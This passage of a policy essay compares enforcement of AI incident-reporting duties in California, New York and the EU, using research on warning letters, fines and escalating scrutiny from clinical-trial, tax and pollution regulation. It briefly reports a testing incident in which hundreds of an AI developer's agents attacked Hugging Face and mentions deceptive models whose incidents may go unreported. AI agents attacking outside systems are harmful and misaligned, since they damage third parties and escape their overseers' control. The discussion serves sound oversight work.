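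No press account of the complaint mentions a claim under SB 53. The state might cite the act to support its first claim, since the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are "unlawful" under other statutes. But neither claim depends on the act, and Bonta had good reasons to avoid it. California's emergency office had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. To enforce SB 53's other duties, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its published framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and that the models were large enough for the act to cover them. The older laws have no computing threshold or minimum number of deaths.

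They also offer a wider range of remedies than SB 53. The state is asking for:

- **Injunctions**, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The state wants OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).
- **Restitution**, which would return money or property that the company gained through unfair competition.
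- **Disgorgement**, which would make the company give up the profits from its misconduct.
- **Civil penalties** of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The state has named two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 more.

The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Counting each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would bring the total to $3.5 million, and counting each of their 17,000 actions would bring it to $85 million, about 15 hours of revenue. The state could also ask the court to count each person whom OpenAI misled. If there were one million, the total would be $5 billion, though a court might well consider that excessive.

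Disgorgement has no fixed limit, but the state would have to show what OpenAI earned from the conduct. That is difficult when the conduct was a test of a model the company never sold. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money by not paying for better monitoring, or that it released other models sooner because of unsafe testing.

An injunction may therefore matter more than the money. It could require a specific safeguard, and a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court, which judges can punish separately. Myrow suggests that an order against OpenAI in its home state would also send a signal to its rivals. The order would not bind them, but it would show them what a California judge considered inadequate.

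SB 53's only sanction is a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. If Bonta chooses not to bring a claim under the act, courts will have no opportunity to decide when a company "discovers" an incident or how deceptive a model must be before its developer has to report it. The act led to no known penalty in its first 11 months, even though the Hugging Face attack happened that year, and this may weaken its deterrent effect on developers.

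The case still gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish. If a company does not follow the safety practices in its published framework, California may be able to call the framework misleading and sue under the Unfair Competition Law, without relying on SB 53's penalty. OpenAI would probably object that legislators set a specific penalty for breaking a framework and that the state should not replace it with a general one.

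Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Such investigations can take years. The White House has so far relied on persuasion. At the end of September, the heads of the largest companies signed a statement with President Trump that promised "robust internal controls", but the commitment is voluntary.

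### New York's two tracks

New York's act treats a missing registration differently from a missing incident report. If a large developer does not register, DIGIT, the state's AI office, can impose a daily penalty after notice and a hearing. The facts should usually be simple to establish, because DIGIT can check whether the company's statement is on file, although a company could dispute that it is large enough to have to register.

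If a developer conceals an incident, the Attorney General has to sue. The act gives the office its quickest sanction for the least dangerous breach. This is understandable, since a concealed incident involves disputed evidence and a possible penalty in the millions, and a company facing that should get a court hearing. But many other breaches are easy to prove and not very serious, such as filing a quarterly risk summary a month late. A lawsuit is out of proportion to these breaches, and DIGIT's daily penalty would suit them well if legislators extended it to cover such documents.

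The registration track may still help with incidents, because the office will know which companies to expect reports from and whom to contact. New York's Attorney General could also use the state's general law against repeated fraud or illegality in business, much as Bonta has used California's.

### Where steps are missing

| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal demand for information** | AI Office; used | Attorney General's subpoena, under general powers; used | Attorney General, under general powers |
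| **Testing the model** | Commission; not used | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| **Order to change practices** | Commission; not used | Court, under general laws; requested | Court, under general laws |
| **Penalty without a court** | Up to 3% of turnover; not used | None in SB 53 | Daily penalty, for registration only |
| **Penalty from a court** | None; courts review the Commission's fine | $1 million per violation under SB 53, not known to have been used; $2,500 under general law, requested | Up to $3 million per violation |

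On paper, the EU has the most complete set of steps. A single authority can move from asking questions to testing, then to requiring changes, and then to imposing a fine. The most obvious gap is the lack of inspections and interviews for models. Another is that Article 101 provides for fines but not daily penalties. If a provider stalls, the Commission must complete the whole procedure for a fine, including preliminary findings and the company's reply, while a daily penalty would cost the provider money much sooner.

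Under SB 53, California's AI act, officials can talk to a developer or take it to court, with no steps in between. Bonta filled this gap with a subpoena and remedies from older laws. This worked partly because the attack was dramatic, the victim was known and the company had admitted its part. It would be much harder to act against a developer that quietly failed to report a deceptive model, because a nuisance claim requires a danger to the public and the state would first have to learn of that danger.

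California, which has fewer steps to take than the EU, sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The EU received the companies' answers after 126 days and had not yet opened proceedings. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days and still faces a dispute over whether its law applies. California has so far only made accusations, and a trial may be years away.

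Some of the missing steps would not need new legislation. If California's emergency office suspected that a developer owed it a report, it could write to the company, explain why, set a deadline for an answer, and warn that it would refer the matter to the Attorney General if the company missed it. The letter would cost almost nothing, and a company that had made an honest mistake could correct it before any lawsuit. A company with something to hide might not answer truthfully unless it believed that a referral and then a lawsuit would follow.

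## Issuing a warning that will be believed

A warning, such as a letter from California's emergency office, should name the breach, set a deadline and state the consequence of missing it. The company also needs reason to believe that the sender can and will impose that consequence.

### What to put in the letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a duty to publish the results of clinical trials. On 17 March 2026 it wrote to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, about a trial of a treatment for nausea in pregnant adolescents. The letter is a good model for an AI authority.

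The FDA identified the trial by its registry number and told Duchesnay that the results appeared to be missing. It added in a footnote that the company had entered some results in June 2022 but never finished submitting them. A detail like this shows that an official has read the file, so the company has less hope that the FDA will drop the matter.

Duchesnay had 30 days to describe what it had done, or to explain why it believed it had complied. After that, the FDA intended to review the case and might issue a formal notice. If Duchesnay still did nothing, it could face a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day. The FDA also asked the company to check all of its other trials.

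The stated consequence is the weakest part of the letter. The FDA committed only to a review and said further steps "may" follow. With this wording, the agency avoids a threat it might not carry out, but the company learns little about how likely a fine is.

Because California's emergency office cannot sue, a developer receiving its letter would have to guess whether the Attorney General would act. A letter signed by both offices would remove some of that doubt. Instead of a fine, the letter could also threaten a subpoena on a fixed date. That threat would be easier to believe because the Attorney General can serve a subpoena without first winning a lawsuit.

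### Reminders, threats and moral appeals

In *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2009) measured how much a threat adds to a letter's effect. Austrian households that own a television or radio must pay a yearly fee, which was then between €206 and €263 for a television. The agency that collects it compares residence records with its list of payers and writes to people who seem to be evading. The researchers sent no letter to a random 5% of more than 50,000 of these people and randomly varied the wording for the rest.

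Every letter asked for a reply within 14 days and came with a sheet stating the maximum fine of €2,180. Some also contained a threat that stressed the high risk of detection and the possible penalties. Others appealed to fairness or mentioned that 94% of households paid, and some combined the threat with one of these messages.

Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people who received a letter began to pay, compared with 0.8% of those who received none. Adding the threat to the standard letter raised the rate by about one percentage point, which meant 15% more payers. The appeal to fairness did not help, and it reduced payment in several groups. Including the 94% figure made no overall difference, although it helped in towns where people believed evasion was common.

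Most of the effect therefore came from getting a letter at all. A follow-up survey showed that the letters made people think detection was much more likely. The letters also enclosed a form and a postpaid envelope, which made paying easier, so fear does not explain the whole increase. The agency kept its inspections the same for everyone, so the different wordings could only change what people believed.

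Those beliefs had some basis, since inspectors did go from door to door. The threat had no effect on recipients who faced no real risk of a sanction. Smaller frontier developers in California are in much the same position because they owe no fine for hiding an incident, so a stern letter would probably not affect them either.

### When a threat costs cooperation

A threat can also destroy goodwill. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, had pairs of strangers, an investor and a trustee, play a game for real money. Each player started with 10 units. The investor could send any part of theirs to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The investor also said how much they would like back, and the trustee then decided how much to return.

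In one version of the game, the investor had no way to penalize a trustee who returned little. In the other, the investor could choose whether to announce in advance a fine of 4 units for returning less than the requested amount.

| | Pairs | Average amount returned | Share of the tripled amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 7.8 | 40.6% |
| Fine available and threatened | 30 | 6.0 | 30.3% |
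| Fine available but not threatened | 15 | 12.5 | 47.6% |

Investors who did not threaten a fine had also sent more money, which made trustees more generous. After allowing for this and for the size of the request, Fehr and Rockenbach found that the threat lowered the amount returned by about 4.6 units. But only 15 investors chose not to threaten a fine, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The size of the fine partly explains the result. A trustee who cared only about money would return at most 4 units to avoid it, but trustees returned 7.8 on average when nobody could fine them. A weak threat can therefore reduce cooperation overall. California's maximum fine of $1 million could have the same effect if a developer that would have reported out of duty starts comparing the fine with the cost of reporting.

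The threat's effect also depended on how much the investor asked for. When investors asked for no more than an equal split, the threat reduced the share returned from 43% to 35.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more than an equal split, the share fell from 60.1% to 22%. A developer is unlikely to think a request is greedy if the law plainly requires the report, but it might object to a threat attached to a demand for every internal message about safety.

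The people in the Austrian experiment were already under suspicion, while the trustees had done nothing wrong. An authority could therefore remind a developer of an approaching deadline without mentioning penalties, and threaten them only after the developer had missed a deadline or given grounds for suspicion. As with the benign big gun, the developer would know about the penalties anyway.

### Warnings compared with imposed sanctions

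*The Effect Of Benefit Sanctions On The Duration Of Unemployment* (Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller, 2005) used Swiss data on unemployed people to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the punishment itself, a comparison that letters to suspected evaders don't allow. The authorities first warned people that they were not meeting the conditions for their benefits, then cut some of those people's benefits. Both the warning and the cut made people leave unemployment faster.

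The threat also affected people who were never sanctioned. Swiss employment offices could decide how closely to monitor jobseekers, and Lalive and colleagues found that closer monitoring shortened unemployment among people whose benefits had not been cut. In *Experiments on Unemployment Benefit Sanctions and Job Search Behaviour*, Boone, Sadrieh and van Ours report a laboratory experiment in which the wish to avoid a sanction had a larger effect than being sanctioned.

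However, faster compliance can also be worse. Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2013), in *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, found that people who had been warned later earned less, and that people whose benefits were cut both earned less and kept their new jobs for a shorter time. They may have accepted the first job they could get. Similarly, a developer might answer a stern warning with a hurried report that meets the deadline but leaves out the cause of the incident. An authority can reduce this risk by asking for the basic facts immediately and setting a later date for the analysis.

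### Clinical trials: a reporting duty without fines

The duty the FDA was enforcing against Duchesnay is the closest precedent for a reporting duty backed by an unused sanction. A 2007 US law generally requires the company, university or other sponsor of a covered trial to post its results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. A sponsor whose drug has failed may want to hide the failure, much as an AI developer may want to hide an incident.

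The FDA starts with a preliminary letter like Duchesnay's, which it calls a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor does not correct the problem, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and daily fines can begin 30 days later. By 2025 inflation had raised the maximum fine to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. That comes to about $5.4 million a year.

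The FDA has never imposed such a fine. The campaign group TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), updated in November, still counted none. In April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026) reported that the agency sent further noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Duchesnay's first letter had given it 30 days, and the second came about seven months later.

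Most sponsors that received a letter obeyed it. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 57 Pre-Notices issued between 2013 and 2021 led to more than 90% compliance. Formal notices also worked. Acceleron, which received the first one in 2021, had published its results in a paywalled journal but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen posted its results within the 30-day deadline, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*.

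Curtin and colleagues also found that sponsors responded faster to formal notices than to Pre-Notices, and faster when the FDA had sent its Pre-Notice promptly. They had only 32 cases, and sponsors may have responded more slowly to late Pre-Notices because a trial is harder to deal with when its staff left years ago. Still, sending a letter promptly takes an authority no more effort than sending it late.

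Few sponsors with missing results ever got a Pre-Notice letter from the FDA. By February 2024, sponsors had posted results for 16,135 of 20,855 covered trials, or 77%, leaving 4,720 missing, the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills News reported. Between the end of 2021 and April 2026 the FDA sent roughly 40 Pre-Notices a year, so the yearly chance of receiving one was below 1%. The letters were persuasive, but for sponsors that had not received one, the threat of enforcement was remote.

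Reporting has nevertheless improved. *The TrialsTracker*, published in 2016, put compliance at about one in five. Of the 4,209 results due by September 2019, sponsors had posted 1,722 (41%) on time, according to figures cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. The 77% in 2024 is not strictly comparable because it includes late results. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of results very likely to be due were missing, while an independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%. The estimates differ because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers.

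The threat of fines may have contributed to this improvement, but so may the clearer rules of 2017, public trackers that name sponsors, and more than 300 letters from the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research. European regulators could not impose fines, but a British parliamentary committee chairman wrote to sponsors, and the European Medicines Agency emailed researchers whose results were missing. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* says that reporting in Europe rose from 50% to 84% in six years, compared with 50% to 76% in the United States. Its author, Till Bruckner, founded TranspariMED and campaigns for such reminders.

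Reminders may clear old cases better than they prevent new ones. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, November 2026) reported that sponsors were posting only 48% of European trial results within the legal deadline, and that regulators were moving towards enforcement.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried mass reminders too, emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. This avoided the slow work of reading each trial's files to see whether the law covered it. Nicholas DeVito, who helps run a tracker of missing results, welcomed the emails but feared they would be a one-off, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project. Others wanted fines. The FDA could in theory have collected more than $120 billion, according to the tracker, but a sum that large probably doesn't frighten sponsors, because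 none expects to pay its share.

The FDA has practical reasons for not imposing fines. In its reply to a petition demanding them, the FDA (2024) explained that it must find witnesses and prove the breach, and that the sponsor can ask for a hearing and then appeal twice, finally to a federal court. It also called Pre-Notices "very effective" and said that all five formal notices issued by then had been resolved. This suggests that it had never needed a fine to deal with a sponsor it had formally pursued, but it had not pursued most of the missing results.

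Posting trial results also costs a company much less than reporting an AI incident, which may bring lawsuits and lost customers. So a warning letter that persuades a company to post results might not persuade one to admit that it lost control of a model.

### What a count of fines cannot show

An authority may have a record of no fines because its threats worked perfectly and everyone complied, or because nobody believed its threats and it never acted on them. This is a selection problem, because sanctions appear on the record only when a threat has failed and the authority has followed up.

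Suppose two authorities are each owed 100 reports:

| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reported on time | 95 | 40 |
| Companies reported after a warning | 5 | 10 |
| Reports still missing | 0 | 50 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 |

Authority A has no reason to fine anyone, while Authority B has 50. The FDA's record resembles both. Sponsors that received a letter complied at a high rate, but thousands of results are missing from sponsors that did not receive one.

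Sanctions look less useful than they are because an authority usually punishes companies that have already ignored its warnings, and these are often the most stubborn. If they comply less afterwards than unpunished companies, the reason may be their stubbornness rather than the sanctions.

Fellner and colleagues dealt with this by assigning the letters at random, so that stubborn people were equally likely to receive each version. Arni and colleagues could not assign benefit cuts at random, so they used a statistical model that allows for hidden differences, such as motivation, that might affect both a person's risk of a sanction and their chance of finding work. Neither method would work well with only a handful of frontier developers. An AI authority would learn more by following each warning to its outcome and publishing how many reports were due and how many were on time, late or still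 missing.

### How empty warnings lose force

When a company obeys a warning, no one finds out whether the authority was bluffing. An authority can therefore issue many warnings without losing credibility, as long as companies obey them. It loses credibility when a company ignores a warning and the authority does nothing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that an authority is serious and a 20% chance that it is bluffing. A serious authority punishes companies half the time when they ignore a warning, and a bluffing one never does. The developer then watches a rival ignore one warning after another without being punished. The odds that the authority is serious start at 4 to 1 and halve with each ignored warning, to 2 to 1 after the first and 1 to 1 after the second.

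| Ignored warnings without a sanction | Chance that the authority is serious | Chance that ignoring the next warning brings a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

If complying costs a developer $2 million and the sanction would cost it $10 million, the developer will comply as long as it thinks the chance of a sanction is at least 20%. If the authority then warns a rival three times without sanctioning it, the developer will think the chance is below 20% and stop complying, even though the authority never threatened the developer itself.

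An authority should therefore limit its threats so that it can pursue every company likely to ignore them. If it has the staff for two cases a year and expects one in five companies to ignore it, it can send about ten threats. It can send reminders more freely if, like the FDA's mass emails, they don't commit it to any particular response. The authority also needs to record when each deadline expires and act soon afterwards, even if the first step is only a subpoena or a formal notice. By July 2026, the table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed neither a response nor a fine for Mezzion, a drug company that had received a formal notice in January, so other sponsors could reasonably doubt that the 30-day deadline would be enforced.

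### Telling quiet compliance from quiet neglect

Anyone can look for missing clinical trial results because the registry lists the trials and their completion dates. No such list exists for AI incidents, so a year without reports may mean that developers were careful, that they hid incidents, or that their incidents fell outside the legal definition.

Inspections can help, but the choice of companies to inspect matters. By October 2023 the FDA had found few breaches in more than 430 inspections covering the trial-reporting rules, but its later analysis suggested that almost three in ten of the results due were missing. The sponsors it inspected may have been unusually careful, or may have corrected mistakes because an inspector was there.

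An AI authority could avoid this mistake by checking every large developer. Each year it could choose a few weeks at random, ask each company for every alert its monitoring system raised in those weeks, and check how staff handled them. If the alerts included a reportable incident that the company had not reported, its silence was neglect. The AI Office could try this through its requests for information, but California's emergency office would need new powers. The method would miss incidents that the monitoring did not detect, so the authority would also have to test whether the monitoring worked.

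A general reminder is an easier way to test whether developers that report nothing are complying. If an authority wrote to every developer about the reporting duty and received several reports of old incidents within a month, it would know that some developers had been failing to report. TranspariMED plans a similar check for clinical trials. It will request the list of sponsors that the FDA emailed, check which have since posted their results and name those that have not.

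### From individuals to large companies

All the experiments on threats described here studied individuals, and the FDA's record only partly makes up for the lack of experiments on companies. Of the agency's first eight formal notices, two went to individual doctors, one to a foundation, and five to drug companies far smaller than OpenAI.

A simple reminder will probably have less effect on a large developer. Many Austrians may have forgotten the television fee or assumed that nobody was checking, but a frontier developer has lawyers who know the reporting rules. In the clinical-trials regime, large companies generally report better than academic medical centres. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, attributes this to the companies' established regulatory departments. When such a company misses a report, it is less likely to have forgotten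 and more likely to have decided that the law did not require one. A warning then has to address the company's legal argument as well as remind it of the duty.

Well-advised recipients may also respond to a threat by defending themselves. Fellner and colleagues describe an experiment in Minnesota in which the tax authorities sent people letters saying that an audit was likely. People on low and middle incomes reported slightly more income, but those on high incomes reported owing less tax, possibly because they could afford advisers and treated the letter as the start of a negotiation. A large AI developer could do the same, for example by sending a narrow answer that concedes as little as possible.

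But a company can calculate the cost of a penalty more carefully than a household can, so the probability and size of the sanction may matter more to it than the letter's wording. Goodwill still matters because employees decide whether to pass on what they know. An engineer may react to an unfair threat much as the trustees did, even if the company's lawyers do not.

A warning's effect depends partly on who reads it. The European Medicines Agency emailed individual researchers, although the duty to report lay with their institutions, and Bruckner thinks this started useful conversations within those institutions. The FDA has considered alerting the leaders of organisations with several missing results. An AI authority could address its warning to the chief executive and require the company to show it to the safety team, so that engineers who knew about an incident would learn that the authority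 was asking about it.

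## Carrying out a sanction and moving up a step

When a company ignores a warning, the authority has to decide whether to do what it threatened. Unlike a threat alone, carrying out the sanction deprives the company of money or freedom. It also shows other companies what the authority is prepared to do.

A sanction can have a large effect on other companies. In the earlier example of empty warnings, a developer saw a rival ignore three warnings without punishment, put the chance of a sanction at only 17%, and stopped complying. If the authority now fines the rival, the developer learns that the authority was not bluffing, because a bluffing authority never punishes anyone. The developer then raises its estimate of the chance of a sanction to 50% and complies again.

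The effect on the punished company is less obvious, because it can't recover a fine by behaving better. A past fine changes the company's later choices only if it makes the next penalty look larger or more likely. New York's act makes the next penalty look larger by setting a higher maximum for repeated violations.

### Fines at American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured both effects at 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. The mills had permits to discharge a limited amount of waste into rivers and had to report their own discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996 they exceeded their limits 423 times. Regulators, mostly state agencies, responded with only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. They also took 44 milder formal steps, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders, and inspected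 each mill about once a year.

The researchers compared the mills' records in the year after a fine in their state with their records at other times, adjusting for differences such as mill size, past pollution and inspection frequency. One additional fine cut the probability of a violation at mills across the state by about 64% in the following year. For the fined mill itself, the reduction was 67%, but the difference could have been due to chance. The milder steps had no detectable effect on any mill.

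Almost all the benefit of a fine therefore came from general deterrence. An authority that checked only whether the fined mill had improved would have badly underestimated the fine's effect. Each jurisdiction had only about nine mills, so managers could easily keep track of their neighbours. Frontier AI developers can also easily keep track of one another.

The estimate is based on few fines, imposed by only eight of the 23 authorities. Regulators also tend to fine mills after a bad period, which might have ended without the fine. But unusually bad periods lasted about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation, so the end of a bad period probably doesn't explain most of the drop. By the second year the reduction had shrunk to about 27% and was no longer statistically significant. An authority that fines one AI developer therefore cannot expect the fine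 to deter the others indefinitely.

The finding on milder steps seems to conflict with the FDA's record, since most sponsors that received its letters posted their trial results. But those sponsors usually had the results already, while a mill might have had to repair equipment or produce less. A modest effect would also have been hard to detect with only 44 cases. Complying can also be expensive for a developer with an incident to report, so it may respond more like a mill.

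Shimshack and Ward left out fines for reporting errors, so their study does not directly show what a fine for a missing report would do. Their later *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008) found that stricter enforcement led even compliant plants to reduce their emissions. The AI equivalent might be a developer that starts reporting borderline incidents after a rival is fined.

Evidence on specific deterrence is less consistent. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses covered by the Clean Water Act. Their answers depended partly on their company's own experience of penalties and on its culture. They responded equally to increases in the size and the likelihood of a fine, whereas businesses in earlier studies responded more to likelihood. However, the managers were saying what they would do, while the mill study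 measured what companies reported doing.

### What managers remember of other companies' penalties

A sanction can deter only companies that hear about it. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose eight serious environmental cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states as the offenders.

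Only 42% of interviewees recognised the case from their own industry, even after hearing a description of it. But 89% could recall at least one fine against another company, and 63% said that such news had at some point led their company to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. The researchers estimate that 10% to 20% had responded to the case in the survey.

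The managers didn't behave as if they were calculating an expected fine. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but those who thought detection and a fine more likely were not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty mostly reminded companies to check their own compliance and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

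Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical companies for a companion study, *Motivating Management* (2004). They found that sustained inspection and enforcement influenced managers far more than individual penalties did. An authority that imposes one high-profile penalty and then does nothing for five years may therefore waste much of its effort.

About 70% of the facilities in the telephone survey had fewer than 100 employees. By the time of the survey, the United States had been enforcing environmental law seriously for more than 25 years, and most companies already assumed that violations led to penalties. Thornton and colleagues warn that their findings are weak evidence about young regulatory programmes, in which news of a penalty may matter more. No authority has yet fined a developer for breaking an AI safety-reporting duty, so developers would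 learn much more from the first such fine than an electroplater learned from another pollution fine in 2000.

### Sanctions alone and in combination

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It grouped the attempts into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Neither laws nor punitive sanctions had a significant effect by themselves. Regulatory policy reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Only combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

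These findings favour an authority that inspects, advises and punishes over one that only fines. Fines may still be useful if they make companies take the inspections seriously. The evaluation organisation 3ie has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. John Braithwaite, who helped devise the enforcement pyramid and might be expected to welcome the result, praised the search for studies in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted that most of the tests had limits.

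### Why companies comply when fines are small

In the 1980s, economists had trouble explaining why so many American companies obeyed pollution rules when inspections were rare and fines were low. Winston Harrington proposed an answer in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). An authority can divide companies into an ordinary group, which it seldom inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines more heavily. It moves violators into the strict group and gives them a chance to return to the ordinary group by complying.

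Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this model in a laboratory. The table uses their figures, converting each experimental dollar to $1,000 and each round to a year.

| | Ordinary group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Average fine for violating all year | $10,000 | $150,000 |
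| Result of an inspection | Violators move to the strict group | Compliant companies have a 90% chance of release |

Suppose compliance costs a company $200,000 a year. In the strict group, the average fine is only $150,000, so a company looking only at the current year would do better by violating. Considering later years changes the calculation. Assume the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

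- If the company is in the strict group and always violates, it never gets out. It pays an average of $150,000 a year, which is worth $150,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $1.5 million, today.
- If the company is in the ordinary group and always violates, it pays $10,000 on average in the first year and has a 20% chance of moving to the strict group. Call its total cost V. Then V = $10,000 + 0.9 × (0.2 × $1.5 million + 0.8 × V), which gives V = $1 million.
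- Getting out of the strict group is therefore worth $500,000.
- A year of compliance gets the company out with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Because the release takes effect a year later, this chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × $500,000, or $202,500.
- Compliance also avoids the average fine of $150,000, so its total benefit is $352,500, well above its cost of $200,000.

In general, let c be the yearly cost of compliance, q the chance of inspection in the strict group, F the fine there, u the chance of release after a good inspection, d today's value of a dollar next year, and W the value of getting out. A company in the strict group complies if:

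c ≤ qF + d × q × u × W

The last term is what the prospect of release adds to the ordinary expected fine. If the authority released only 10% of the companies that passed an inspection, the total benefit would fall from $352,500 to $172,500 and the company would stop complying. A strict regime that companies can almost never leave therefore loses much of its power to make them comply, which supports Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to ease off once a company cooperates.

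Release from the strict group can also be too easy. In the ordinary group, the average fine is only $10,000, so the company violates until an inspector catches it. It then complies until its release and starts violating again. With a 90% chance of release after each good inspection, it spends 31% of its time in the strict group. With a 25% chance, compliance would still be worthwhile, at a benefit of $206,250, and the company would spend 62% of its time in the strict group.

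This cycle is a serious problem for AI incidents, because an authority can't accept a developer that hides them until it is caught. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that the two groups don't help if the authority wants every company to comply all the time. A company that always complies has the same costs in both groups, so the threat of a move doesn't affect it.

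That changes if being in the strict group is itself expensive, for example because companies in it must pay for independent audits and extra monitoring. With the table's figures, the company would comply even in the ordinary group if these requirements cost at least $533,000 a year. An AI authority could impose such requirements if the law let it order close supervision.

Real people respond less neatly than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students decide repeatedly whether to comply, for real money. With the costs and chances used above, the model predicts that nobody in the ordinary group will comply and everybody in the strict group will. The compliance rates were 11% in the ordinary group and 63% in the strict group. As the model predicts, students violated more often when compliance cost more or release was less likely.

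The model also assumes that companies are alike and that the authority knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may fail without these assumptions. An AI authority would know only roughly what a damaging report costs a developer. *Regulatory dealing* explains the high compliance differently, as a bargain in which the regulator tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI authority might overlook a late quarterly summary from a developer that always reports incidents promptly, but it would be absurd to tolerate a hidden incident in return for good paperwork.

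### What escalation achieved in air-pollution enforcement

The EPA runs a system much like Harrington's. It classes a plant that breaks air-pollution rules as a violator. If the breaches are serious or repeated, the plant can become a "high priority violator", which means more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this escalation achieves.

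Their example is an oil refinery in Texas. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak put the refinery in the high-priority group. The next year it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, but this time the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery left the group in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control, including better emissions monitoring.

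Blundell and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013, according to an earlier version of their paper from 2019.

| Plant's status | Inspected in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

The researchers inferred from plants' investments how much the owners disliked fines, inspections and high-priority status. They then simulated a system that fined all violators alike. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its actual level, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

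Escalation works better because it saves the heavy fines for plants that don't fix their problems. Many others make repairs to avoid those fines, and the regulator rarely has to fine them much. Increasing fines more sharply from one step to the next would help far less. In the 2019 version, doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Plants also disliked high-priority status itself. By one estimate, it was as unwelcome to the average plant as a fine of $10,900 every quarter.

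These results come from a simulation that assumes plant owners correctly anticipate how regulators behave. Under this system, regulators deliberately penalize first violations lightly so that they can keep harsher penalties in reserve for later ones. Like tit for tat, this approach suits small leaks better than the first concealment of a dangerous AI incident.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is supposed to stop. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the number stayed high.

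Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Afterwards, they could think of lateness as a service they paid for. They may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. A developer could draw the same conclusion from a $1 million fine for hiding an incident, especially if it had feared something much worse.

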